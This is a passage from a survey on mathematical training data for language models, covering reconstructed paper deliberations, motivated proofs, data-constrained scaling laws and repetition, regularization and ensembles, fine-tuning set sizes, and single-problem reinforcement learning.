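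q, p, c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ, c*, a

Only the sections and the abstract come from the original paper. The generating model wrote each deliberation, cᵢ, after reading the finished section and summaries of the others. The student model trains on everything except the request, and has to predict the deliberation before it reaches the section. The method roughly doubles the amount of text, to between 57 and 60 billion tokens.

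The team made three versions of the reconstructed documents, using Qwen3.5 generators with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For each version, they continued pretraining Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, on 30 billion tokens of the reconstructed documents and 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. One control used 30 billion tokens of the plain papers instead, and another used only web pages. The team then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning for the ability under test. Because the reconstructed documents are twice as long as the papers, the models trained on them saw only about half as much of the papers' original text as the plain-paper control.

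| Continued pretraining | Writing average | Questions on papers (Qasper) | Long documents, up to 32,000 tokens | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 46.3 |
| Web pages only | 51.1 | not reported | not reported | 44.3 |
| Plain papers and web pages | 52.1 | 35.9 | 43.1 | not reported |
| Reconstructed, 4B generator | 54.3 | 38.5 | 37.9 | 46.8 |
| Reconstructed, 9B generator | 53.5 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 46.7 |
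| Reconstructed, 27B generator | 53.6 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 45.7 |

Training on plain papers again did little, at least for writing. The three models trained on reconstructed papers scored 1.6 to 2.4 points higher than the model that was only fine-tuned, and most of that gain came from academic writing tasks. On a benchmark for writing to a specified length, all three scored slightly below that model. GPT-5.5 graded the writing. When two other language models graded it, every model trained on reconstructed papers still beat every reference model, but nobody has checked whether human readers would agree.

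The reading results were mixed. Only the 27B version clearly improved at answering questions about papers, and the 4B version got slightly worse. Models trained on plain papers beat the 4B and 9B versions on long documents of up to 32,000 tokens. These test sets are small, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

The three versions scored about the same on reasoning as fine-tuning alone. The best gained half a point on an average of five tests, and the 27B version lost a little. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, they scored 83.4, 84.4 and 80.6, compared with 83.2 without the extra training. The main benefit was avoiding the two-point loss that came from training on web pages alone. The comparison didn't include a model trained on the plain papers, so we can't tell whether the reconstructed deliberation helped or the papers themselves did.

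Distillation is a less likely explanation here than in *Data Darwinism*, because the smallest generator gave the best writing average. That generator had fewer parameters than the student, although it belongs to a newer family and may be more capable. Yet the added text reflects the generator's style. On the same 10,000 papers, the 9B model used the word "wait" more than three times as often as the 27B model, which used "furthermore" and "ultimately" more often. A paper's authors cannot have thought in all three styles, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that what the authors considered remains unknown. A reconstruction from the finished paper gives a plausible route to the result, but it can't recover the routes that failed.

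### What mathematicians do not write down

Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, argue in *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) that the main weakness of mathematical training data is that it leaves out how proofs were found. They say that journals accept proofs for being correct, and that page limits and custom encourage authors to condense them. The condensed proofs omit the reason for each step, the failed attempts and the choice of one method over another. Few papers describe the examples the author worked through, the conjectures that turned out to be false or the definitions that proved awkward.

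To describe what is missing, they borrow the idea of a motivated proof from the mathematician George Pólya, who introduced it in 1949. A motivated proof makes clear where each step comes from. One of their examples starts with an algebraic quantity x for which some power is zero, such as x³ = 0, and claims that 1 + x has an inverse. A typical textbook proof announces the inverse and checks it:

(1 + x)(1 − x + x²) = 1 + x³ = 1

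Every step is there, and nothing needs expanding in the sense of *Data Darwinism*. Still, a student may wonder how anyone thought of 1 − x + x². The motivated version treats the inverse as an unknown. The only materials available are numbers and powers of x, so try a + bx + cx². Multiplying by 1 + x gives

a + (a + b)x + (b + c)x² + cx³

For this to equal 1, a must be 1, b must be −1 and c must be 1. That leaves the last term, which is zero because x³ = 0. A reader who had never seen the answer could find it this way, and the process shows why the theorem needs some power of x to be zero.

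The choice of method can be just as hard to recover. To show that the solution u of an equation does not grow too fast, a mathematician often looks for a quantity E, calculated from u, whose rate of change is at most a constant C times E, which implies that E(t) ≤ E(0)eᶜᵗ. Frieder and colleagues note that in practice one tries various guesses for E. For the equation du/dt = u − u³, the guess E = u fails when u is negative, because the rate of change can be positive while CE is negative. The guess E = u² works, since dE/dt = 2u² − 2u⁴ ≤ 2E. A paper would probably begin with "Let E = u²", so a model trained on it would be trained on the successful guess without the failed one that led to it.

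Models might be able to supply the motivation afterwards. Frieder and colleagues asked two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.2, for motivated proofs of five elementary results. Both sometimes succeeded, but they often wrote a chatty introduction and then presented the key object without explaining where it came from, or reached a known answer through steps that made no sense. Current models are far more capable, but any reconstruction carries the same risk of working backwards from a known answer.

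Judging the results is difficult too. When the two models were asked whether a proof was motivated, o1-preview was right 52 times out of 54. Llama accepted 12 of 15 unmotivated proofs written by a model, possibly because their length and conversational tone resembled those of motivated proofs. *Data Darwinism* chose its rewriting model partly by asking a language model which version a new doctoral student would find easier to follow. Such a judge may also give more weight to an explanation's tone than to its content.

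### Practice or better records

The main reply to Frieder and colleagues is that a model does not need to read about other people's failures if it can learn from its own through reinforcement learning. Its route to a proof may differ from the author's, but that hardly matters if the proof is correct. Frieder and colleagues allowed for this in 2024, when they wrote that time would tell whether proof search could succeed without human-annotated proofs.

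Later events have strengthened the reply, most obviously AI solutions to open problems, such as OpenAI's solution to one on the Navier–Stokes equations. These solutions are not a clean test, because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, which may have included records of human problem-solving. But models have now done research mathematics even though no large public archive of motivated proofs exists, so it is hard to maintain that they need one.

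The argument for records is better where no check is available. A proof checker can confirm a theorem but cannot say whether a definition is the right one, whether a conjecture is worth a year's work or whether an explanation helps a human reader. Frieder and colleagues doubted that mathematics would soon reduce to proof search for this reason. Records could also save effort on long projects, where rediscovering a dead end might take a great deal of computation. (In laboratory sciences, where failed experiments often go unpublished, rediscovery costs more still.)

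Frieder and colleagues suggest several ways to collect such records. The easiest is to transcribe lectures, seminars and panel discussions that are already online, along with videos of mathematicians solving problems aloud, such as Gowers's. Speakers explain their reasons more freely than authors do, though a lecture may come long after the discovery. More ambitious projects would document a piece of research from its first idea to publication, or record conversations at conferences. Both would require mathematicians to accept being observed, and documenting research from start to finish would also add to their work.

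These sources would supply little text. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is about 12,000 tokens, less than the average arXiv paper, so even a million hours of recordings would yield only 12 billion tokens. Much of that would be routine exposition. The reason to collect these records is that they cover material that papers leave out.

Frieder and colleagues also propose more structured data. For growth estimates, each item could list the equation, the chosen quantity E, its derivative, the bound and the conclusion, with varied explanations in between. A computer could generate many such items and check the algebra. The approach suits routine techniques but becomes unwieldy for research in topology, where Frieder and colleagues describe arguments with eight or more stages and several choices at each. For the newest methods, only a handful of people may be able to provide the examples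 a model needs.

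## What happens when text is repeated

The mathematical literature, at roughly 80 billion tokens, would fill only a small part of a large training run, but a developer can train on it more than once. How much each extra pass helps depends on the model's size, the amount of unique text and the precautions against overfitting. Most measurements of this effect come from small models trained on ordinary web pages.

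### The scaling law for unique text

Developers predict the result of a training run with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many smaller runs. The standard one is the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which takes its name from a model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β

L is the model's average loss per token on text kept out of training. These studies use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. N is the number of parameters, and U is the number of unique tokens, each used once in training. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can fully predict the next word. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/U^β is the loss added by the limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and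 U grow.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the law to web text. With its constants, a model with 250 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.838 + 0.656 + 0.355 = 2.85 nats. Ten times as many parameters would halve the middle term to 0.329 but leave the last one at 0.355. Without more text, the predicted loss would stay above 2.19 however large the model.

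The best balance follows from the compute formula, C ≈ 6NU. With C fixed, a larger model leaves less compute for text. The loss is lowest when a small shift in either direction would gain nothing, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/U^β

As the budget grows, N^α and U^β must therefore grow in proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues found that α and β were about equal, so model size and text should each grow with the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, the model should be ten times larger and train on ten times as much text. The exponents vary between studies. In the fit by Lovelace and colleagues, α is 0.30 and β is 0.43, so text should grow somewhat more slowly than the model, but both still have to grow.

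Hoffmann and colleagues' results also imply a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 80 billion tokens suit a model with 4 billion parameters, which takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations to train. The largest K2-Horizon model used roughly a thousand times as much compute.

### A forecast of when public text would run out

If text has to grow with compute, it will eventually run short. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text and forecast when a single training run would use all of it. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each, with about 4 bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens.

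Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text was good enough for training. They then raised the total to allow for several epochs, and estimated a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, where several of the team worked, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training set identified in the 2024 forecast was the 15 trillion tokens used for Meta's Llama 3, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, a single training run would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Developers who train small models on extra text, to make them cheaper to use, would reach the limit about a year sooner. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. The 2024 version moved the date back, partly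 because it counted well-filtered web pages as good text and allowed for repetition.

The forecast period has now begun, and the published figures are well below the trend. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached about 86 trillion in 2026. Soofi S, an open model from that year, trained on 27 trillion, about 9% of the estimated stock. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their totals, so one of them may have trained a model on much more.

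Developers have started to act as if good text were scarce. Lovelace and colleagues point to strict quality filters, repeated use of the best subsets and mid-training on specialised corpora. Synthetic text, which Villalobos and colleagues considered one of the most promising ways around a shortage, is now a standard part of training data. Research mathematics has long been short of text, since its whole literature amounts to less than 0.03% of the estimated stock.

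### The 2023 rule for repeated text

The most widely used estimate of how useful repeated text is for training comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, on parts of a web corpus called C4. In one comparison, a model trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

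Their rule assumes that each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives an effective amount of data, D′, the amount of fresh text that would produce the same loss:

D′ = U + U × k × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/k))

R is the number of epochs, and k is a constant that controls how fast the value fades. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted k to 182 of their runs and got 15.39, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. For 80 billion unique tokens, four epochs give

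80 + 80 × 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) ≈ 298 billion

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 billion | 157 billion | 97% |
| 4 | 320 billion | 298 billion | 91% |
| 8 | 640 billion | 530 billion | 80% |
| 16 | 1.28 trillion | 847 billion | 64% |
| 40 | 3.2 trillion | 1.21 trillion | 36% |

With any number of epochs, the total stays below 80 × (1 + 15.39) billion, or about 1.31 trillion.

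If the rule holds for mathematics, four passes over the literature would be worth more, token for token, than one pass over all of MegaMath's ordinary web pages, and forty passes would be worth more than Qwen2.5-Math's trillion training tokens.

The estimate for four epochs is much more reliable than the one for forty. Lovelace and colleagues refitted k and got 7.75 on their own runs and 23.82 on runs from the 2023 study. With those values, four epochs are equivalent to between 279 and 306 billion tokens of new text, while forty epochs are equivalent to between 0.7 and 1.6 trillion.

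The rule also can't describe a run that gets worse, because its formula never lets an extra epoch increase the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise when they used too many epochs or parameters, and they removed these runs from the fit as outliers where they could identify them. They expected suitable regularization, meaning any technique that discourages overfitting, to prevent the increase.

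### Why more epochs can make a model worse

A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Suppose one web page misprints the sum of the first n odd numbers as n³ instead of n². A model that sees the page once will barely change. After forty passes it may have memorized the misprint, which lowers its loss on that page and raises it on every page with the correct formula. Larger models can memorize more, and a smaller corpus is easier to memorize.

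Lovelace and colleagues add this effect to the scaling law as a separate penalty. In its simplest form, the law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

The third term now counts repeated tokens as new ones, so it keeps falling. The last term is the penalty, which grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. The constant P measures how prone a training recipe is to overfitting. With one epoch the penalty is zero, and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

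The simple penalty was tested on models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on web text for up to 16 epochs. On runs with more than one epoch, it explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the 2023 rule. It also fitted the 2023 study's own data better, at 94% against 84%.

A more flexible version, with three extra exponents, fitted best, and its penalty grows faster than the number of repeats. The table applies this version's constants to a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens. The first two terms of the law, which don't depend on the number of epochs, add up to 2.49 nats.

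| Epochs | Cost of too little text | Overfitting penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 3.21 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 |

Between 8 and 16 epochs, the benefit of further practice is 0.15 nats while the penalty rises by 0.35, so the model gets worse.

The two laws predict different optimal model sizes and numbers of epochs for the same compute. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the 2023 law predicts that 950 million parameters and seven epochs are optimal, while the corrected law predicts 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models and reported their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens that would be just as hard to predict.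 Lower perplexity is better, and the larger model scored 17.73 compared with 19.34 for the smaller one.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeats directly, rather than inferring it from a fitted law, by comparing each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The best number of epochs depended on how much unique text the model had for its size. With 1 billion unique tokens, loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, but after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed close to 4.

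Mathematics resembles the first case, because models are getting larger while the literature hardly grows. A developer who moves to a larger model should therefore expect to make fewer passes over the same papers, at least with an ordinary training recipe.

These results can also be applied to the 80 billion tokens, though with caution, because that corpus is more than ten times larger than any in the experiments by Lovelace and colleagues. For a model with 4 billion parameters, four epochs would reduce the loss caused by too little text by about 0.05 nats. The simple penalty for repetition would be about 0.004 nats and the flexible one 0.008, so four epochs look worthwhile under either version. Forty epochs would bring a benefit of 0.09 nats, but the penalty would be 0.05 under the simple version and 0.60 under the flexible one, so the net effect could be anything from a gain of about 0.04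 nats to a harm of about 0.51. The figure of 1.2 trillion equivalent tokens is therefore best treated as an optimistic guess.

### Regularization and ensembles

A developer can reduce the penalty by changing the training recipe, most simply by strengthening weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. A parameter stays large only if many examples keep reinforcing it, so patterns that occur in a single document tend to fade. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. The stronger decay made models slightly worse when they saw the text only once, but better when the text was repeated often enough.

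In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With standard weight decay, their lowest loss was about 3.75, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew, along a curve that levels off at 3.43.

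Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and order of documents, and averaged their predictions. Each model overfits in its own way, so averaging cancels some of the errors. Three models with 300 million parameters each reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

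An ensemble of unlimited models, each of unlimited size, would reach an estimated loss of 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. That figure is uncertain because it comes from fitting a curve to the limits of other fitted curves. The best ensemble actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

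An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members, but distilling it into a single model can recover most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original corpus. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model without distillation.

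*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) has since confirmed the value of strong weight decay and added another technique. The researchers trained models on 100 million tokens, and tuning weight decay cut the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. They then hid random tokens in a second copy of each passage and trained the model to predict the next token from both copies. A model can't rely on one memorized name or phrase if that phrase is often missing.

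Masking lowered the loss by only 0.006 for the smallest model, with 72 million parameters, and by about 0.03 for the largest, with 1.4 billion. The team estimate that masking has the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. It also lowered the loss on code by 0.008 to 0.020. Masking reduces the amount of unique text needed but uses more compute, because each batch requires two passes through the model.

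*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) addressed a strange problem with the corrected law, which was that following it with a larger compute budget could produce a worse model when the corpus was small. This happened partly because Lovelace and colleagues used the same weight decay for every run in a series. Large models and long runs therefore had too little regularization, and the law was fitted as if their overfitting were unavoidable.

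Baron and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and weight decay at 110 combinations of corpus size, model size and number of epochs. They found that the best weight decay rises by about 58% when the number of epochs doubles, and falls by about 45% when the amount of text doubles. They also added the number of ensemble members to the scaling law, so that it could be used to decide how to split a budget between larger models, more epochs and more ensemble members.

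With 100 million unique tokens, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute, which is 8% lower perplexity. With ten times the compute, its loss fell below 3.20, which is 14% lower perplexity than the earlier recipe's best. Better settings therefore account for more than half of the 14% reduction. The rest required extra compute, which would not have lowered the earlier recipe's loss.

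Ensembles pay off only when compute is plentiful relative to text. Baron and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the budget at which a second model becomes worthwhile:

C ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9

For 100 million tokens, this is about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. For 80 billion, it would be about 7 × 10²⁴, more than three times the compute of the largest K2-Horizon run. The second figure is a very long extrapolation, since the largest corpus in the study had 400 million tokens, but it suggests that a developer would do better to tune weight decay for the mathematical literature before training an ensemble.

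### How far the results apply to mathematics

Kim and colleagues tested these methods on mathematical text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3.2 3B on a rewritten version of MegaMath's web pages. They compared using 4 billion tokens of it with using the full 73 billion.

| Continued pretraining | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 6.9 | 35.1 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 38.4 | 14.4 | 39.0 |
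| 4 billion, smaller batches | 44.5 | 17.6 | 41.3 |
| 4 billion, smaller batches, several epochs | 44.1 | 19.7 | 42.6 |
| The same, with an ensemble of eight | 53.0 | 23.5 | 45.3 |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 49.5 | 23.4 | 44.8 |

The ensemble matched the model trained on the full corpus, using about one eighteenth of the text. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because the run on all 73 billion tokens kept the original batch size, and smaller batches alone had improved results a lot. Repetition by itself added about two points on MATH and nothing on GSM8K. Extra weight decay, the main remedy in the other experiments, didn't help here.

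No comparable test exists for research papers, so any claim about repeating them is an inference from other kinds of text. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on seven sources and found that more predictable text could be repeated fewer times before the model got worse. After 16 epochs, the model trained on code was clearly worse than it had been at its best, while the one trained on books was not. Papers combine prose with repetitive LaTeX commands, so their limit could fall between those of code and books.

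Repetition probably doesn't explain why DeepSeek gained so little from arXiv papers, since its small model did about equally badly on MATH after 17 passes over one collection and 5 over another. If a model learns little from a paper the first time, a rule that values the second reading at 97% of the first promises little as well. Rewriting the paper may then help more than repeating it. (Repeating a problem in reinforcement learning is different, since the model writes new attempts each time.)

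A developer would also rarely train on papers alone. Ten passes over 80 billion tokens would make up about 5% of a run the size of K2-Horizon's, with other text in between. Chai and Xiong found that repeating part of the training text did only about a quarter of the harm implied by their rule for a whole corpus. In one test, half of a model's training tokens came from a subset used eight times, and the model's loss rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 bits per byte of text, while using the subset twice raised the loss by almost nothing.

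The spacing of the repeats mattered more. Showing a model the same portion of text many times in a row raised its loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole training run. Too much repetition can hurt even when the repeated text is mixed with other data. In an older experiment that Muennighoff and colleagues cite, repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

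## How many problems and solutions reasoning training needs

Developers can reuse a problem more freely than a page of text, because a model can write a new solution each time. Published estimates of how many distinct problems reasoning training needs range from a single problem to several hundred thousand. Much of that range reflects differences in how much mathematics the models had already learned.

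### Small and large fine-tuning sets

Early in 2025 two groups found that about a thousand worked solutions could turn a general model into a strong solver of competition problems. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them from NuminaMath, an open collection of mathematics problems. They had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace and an answer for each one. They dropped badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces.

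Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on the 1,000 examples raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7 to 50.0. Training on all 59,000 examples raised it to 53.3, a difference of one problem on the 30-problem test, but took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a review, puts the cost of the smaller run at a few tens of dollars. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave a score of only 36.7, so the selection probably mattered.

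*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples, chosen from tens of millions of problems by keeping those that even strong reasoning models often failed. Trained on these examples, the same 32-billion-parameter model scored 57.1 on the 2024 AIME. It scored 50.2 when trained on 114,000 examples from an early version of OpenThoughts, a series of open fine-tuning sets. Training on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions lowered its score from 16.5 to 6.5. Those solutions lack the long checking and backtracking of a reasoning model, so the drop probably reflects their style more than their number. The two teams measured the same starting model at 26.7 and 16.5, so small differences between their results should carry little weight.

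Ye and colleagues ran two further tests with 500 problems each. Replacing easy problems with past AIME questions raised the 2024 AIME score by 16 points, to 51.5. When the problems stayed the same, training on the best-explained solutions gave a score about 15 points higher than training on the most abbreviated ones.

Large sets can still do better, especially with smaller models. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports four generations of a 7-billion-parameter model.

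| Fine-tuning set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

Size doesn't explain all of the improvement. The last set is only slightly larger than the one before, yet the 2025 AIME score rose by almost 15 points. Guha and colleagues had run more than 1,000 experiments to improve the recipe, most of them with 31,600 examples. They found that a few good sources of questions worked better than a wide mixture, and that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, despite being a weaker model. Collecting 16 answers to each question also produced large gains. At that rate, 1.2 million examples require only about 75,000 distinct questions.

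*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set, OpenMathReasoning, with 540,000 problems and 3.2 million solutions. The problems come from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The team generated up to 32 solutions per problem, 5.2 million in total, and discarded the 2 million whose final answers were wrong. If the remaining solutions average 8,000 tokens, they total about 26 billion tokens, a third of the estimate for the whole mathematical literature.

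It is unclear whether discarding wrong solutions was worth the effort. Guha and colleagues found no significant benefit from any of the many ways they tried to filter answers. In the s1 set, a grading model judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. These results fit the K2 Team's argument that a failed solution still contains many valid steps.

### Why small sets need a well-trained model

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on their 817 examples. It scored 10.0 on the 2024 AIME and about 60 on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. The newer Qwen2.5 model, fine-tuned on the same examples, scored 57.1 and 94.8. They attribute the difference to the mathematics and code in Qwen2.5's pretraining. The two models also went through different post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but the 47-point gap on AIME is hard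 to explain without it.

Muennighoff and colleagues also suggest that their model's pretraining had already included large amounts of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples activated an existing ability. Pretraining had changed by then. According to Ye and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens in total and Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone.

Scores also depend on model size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the 17,000 Bespoke-Stratos examples scored 14.3 on the 2024 AIME, while Muennighoff and colleagues list 63.3 for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of examples from the same project. Guha and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on LIMO's examples and on an improved version of the s1 set, and both sets produced worse results than OpenThoughts3.

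A small training set also depends on a much larger supply of problems. Ye and colleagues' model needed to train on only 817, but these were chosen from tens of millions that someone had to write or collect and that several strong models had to attempt.

Small sets remain useful in research. *SCALE* (December 2025) describes fine-tuning four models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on 800 solutions. Small sets can also help start a large collection. Moshkov and colleagues wanted solutions that used Python, but DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did not produce them when prompted. The model trained on LIMO's 817 examples still followed instructions well, so they used it to generate the first batch. After filtering, 15,000 of those solutions remained, and repeated rounds of training and generation expanded them to 1.7 million.

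By 2026, some developers of open models, including those of K2-Horizon and daVinci-LLM, had moved large numbers of worked solutions into pretraining. A thousand examples may be enough to fine-tune such a model, but only because it has already trained on millions of others.

DeepSeek's figures also show how much data can be used before reinforcement learning or instead of it. Muennighoff and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 800,000 fine-tuning examples for the smaller models it distilled from R1, and far more for R1 itself. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 on the 2024 AIME, well above s1. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that score.

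### Which problems a model can learn from

Reinforcement learning scores each attempt at a problem against the other attempts in its group, so a group with only right or only wrong answers provides no training signal. The number of suitable problems is therefore smaller than the total.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and makes G independent attempts. The chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is

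1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, so only about 15% of groups are useful. A problem that the model solves 99% of the time is just as unhelpful, because all 16 attempts succeed with the same probability.

| Success rate | Useful groups, 16 attempts | Useful groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
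| 1% or 99% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% or 90% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A rare success receives a large advantage, but at a 1% success rate the model needs more than 100 attempts on average to produce one useful group.

As a model improves, fewer of its problems remain useful for training. If a model solves each of 10,000 problems half the time and makes a group of 16 attempts at each, almost every group is useful. Once it solves them 99.9% of the time, a full pass still takes 160,000 attempts but yields only about 160 useful groups. The developer then needs problems that the stronger model still fails fairly often and whose answers a program can check.

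Even competition problems eventually become too easy for models. Research papers contain harder mathematics, but mostly as proofs without a short final answer. Moshkov and colleagues partly solved this problem for forum questions by having a language model turn proof questions into related questions with answers, which make up 260,000 of their 540,000 problems. Developers can also generate new problems or check formal proofs.

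Larger groups of attempts find more of the rare successes but use more compute per problem. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 attempts per problem on models with 7 billion parameters. For a given number of problems, groups of 32 gave the best results. With little compute, smaller groups did better because the model could work through more problems.

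### From thousands of problems to billions of tokens

A model can write a large amount of text from a modest set of problems. If it attempts each of 10,000 problems 16 times per pass and makes 10 passes through the set, it writes 1.6 million solutions. At 8,000 tokens each, that is 12.8 billion tokens, about as many as in all the mathematics papers on arXiv. If a problem and its answer take 100 tokens, the original set contains only 1 million tokens.

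Known sets for reinforcement learning are somewhat larger than this example. Guha and colleagues list 57,000 problems for AceReason and 119,000 for Skywork-OR1, two open 7-billion-parameter models from 2025. On the 2025 AIME, AceReason scored 50.7 and Skywork-OR1 scored 47.3, while the model trained on the 1.2 million OpenThoughts3 examples, without reinforcement learning, scored 53.3. The two models trained with reinforcement learning used many fewer problems but did not score clearly higher, and both started from a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's solutions.

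### Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, April 2025) reduced the number of problems to one. In its main example, the pressure P of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area A and the cube of the wind speed V, so P = kAV³. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet, and the problem is to find the speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet.

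The first case gives k = 1/256, and the second then gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.7. The recorded answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, could usually do everything except the cube root. It answered 12.7 in about 58% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in about 6%.

After reinforcement learning on this one problem, the model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0 to 72.8. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it gave 73.6. The table shows the results of several controls.

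| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Sail problem and a solution shown in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Bonus for varied output, no reward for answers | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| One problem, reward for answer format only | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| One problem, reward for the answer on file | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems, reward for the answers on file | 73.6 | 35.9 |

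About two thirds of the average gain came from learning to format answers so the grading program could read them. The untrained model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and on MATH500 it put its answer in the required box only 60% of the time. The remaining 5.8 points are better evidence of improved reasoning. Much of the benefit of training on the 1,209 problems also came from formatting, since rewarding format alone on that set gave an average score of 28.7.

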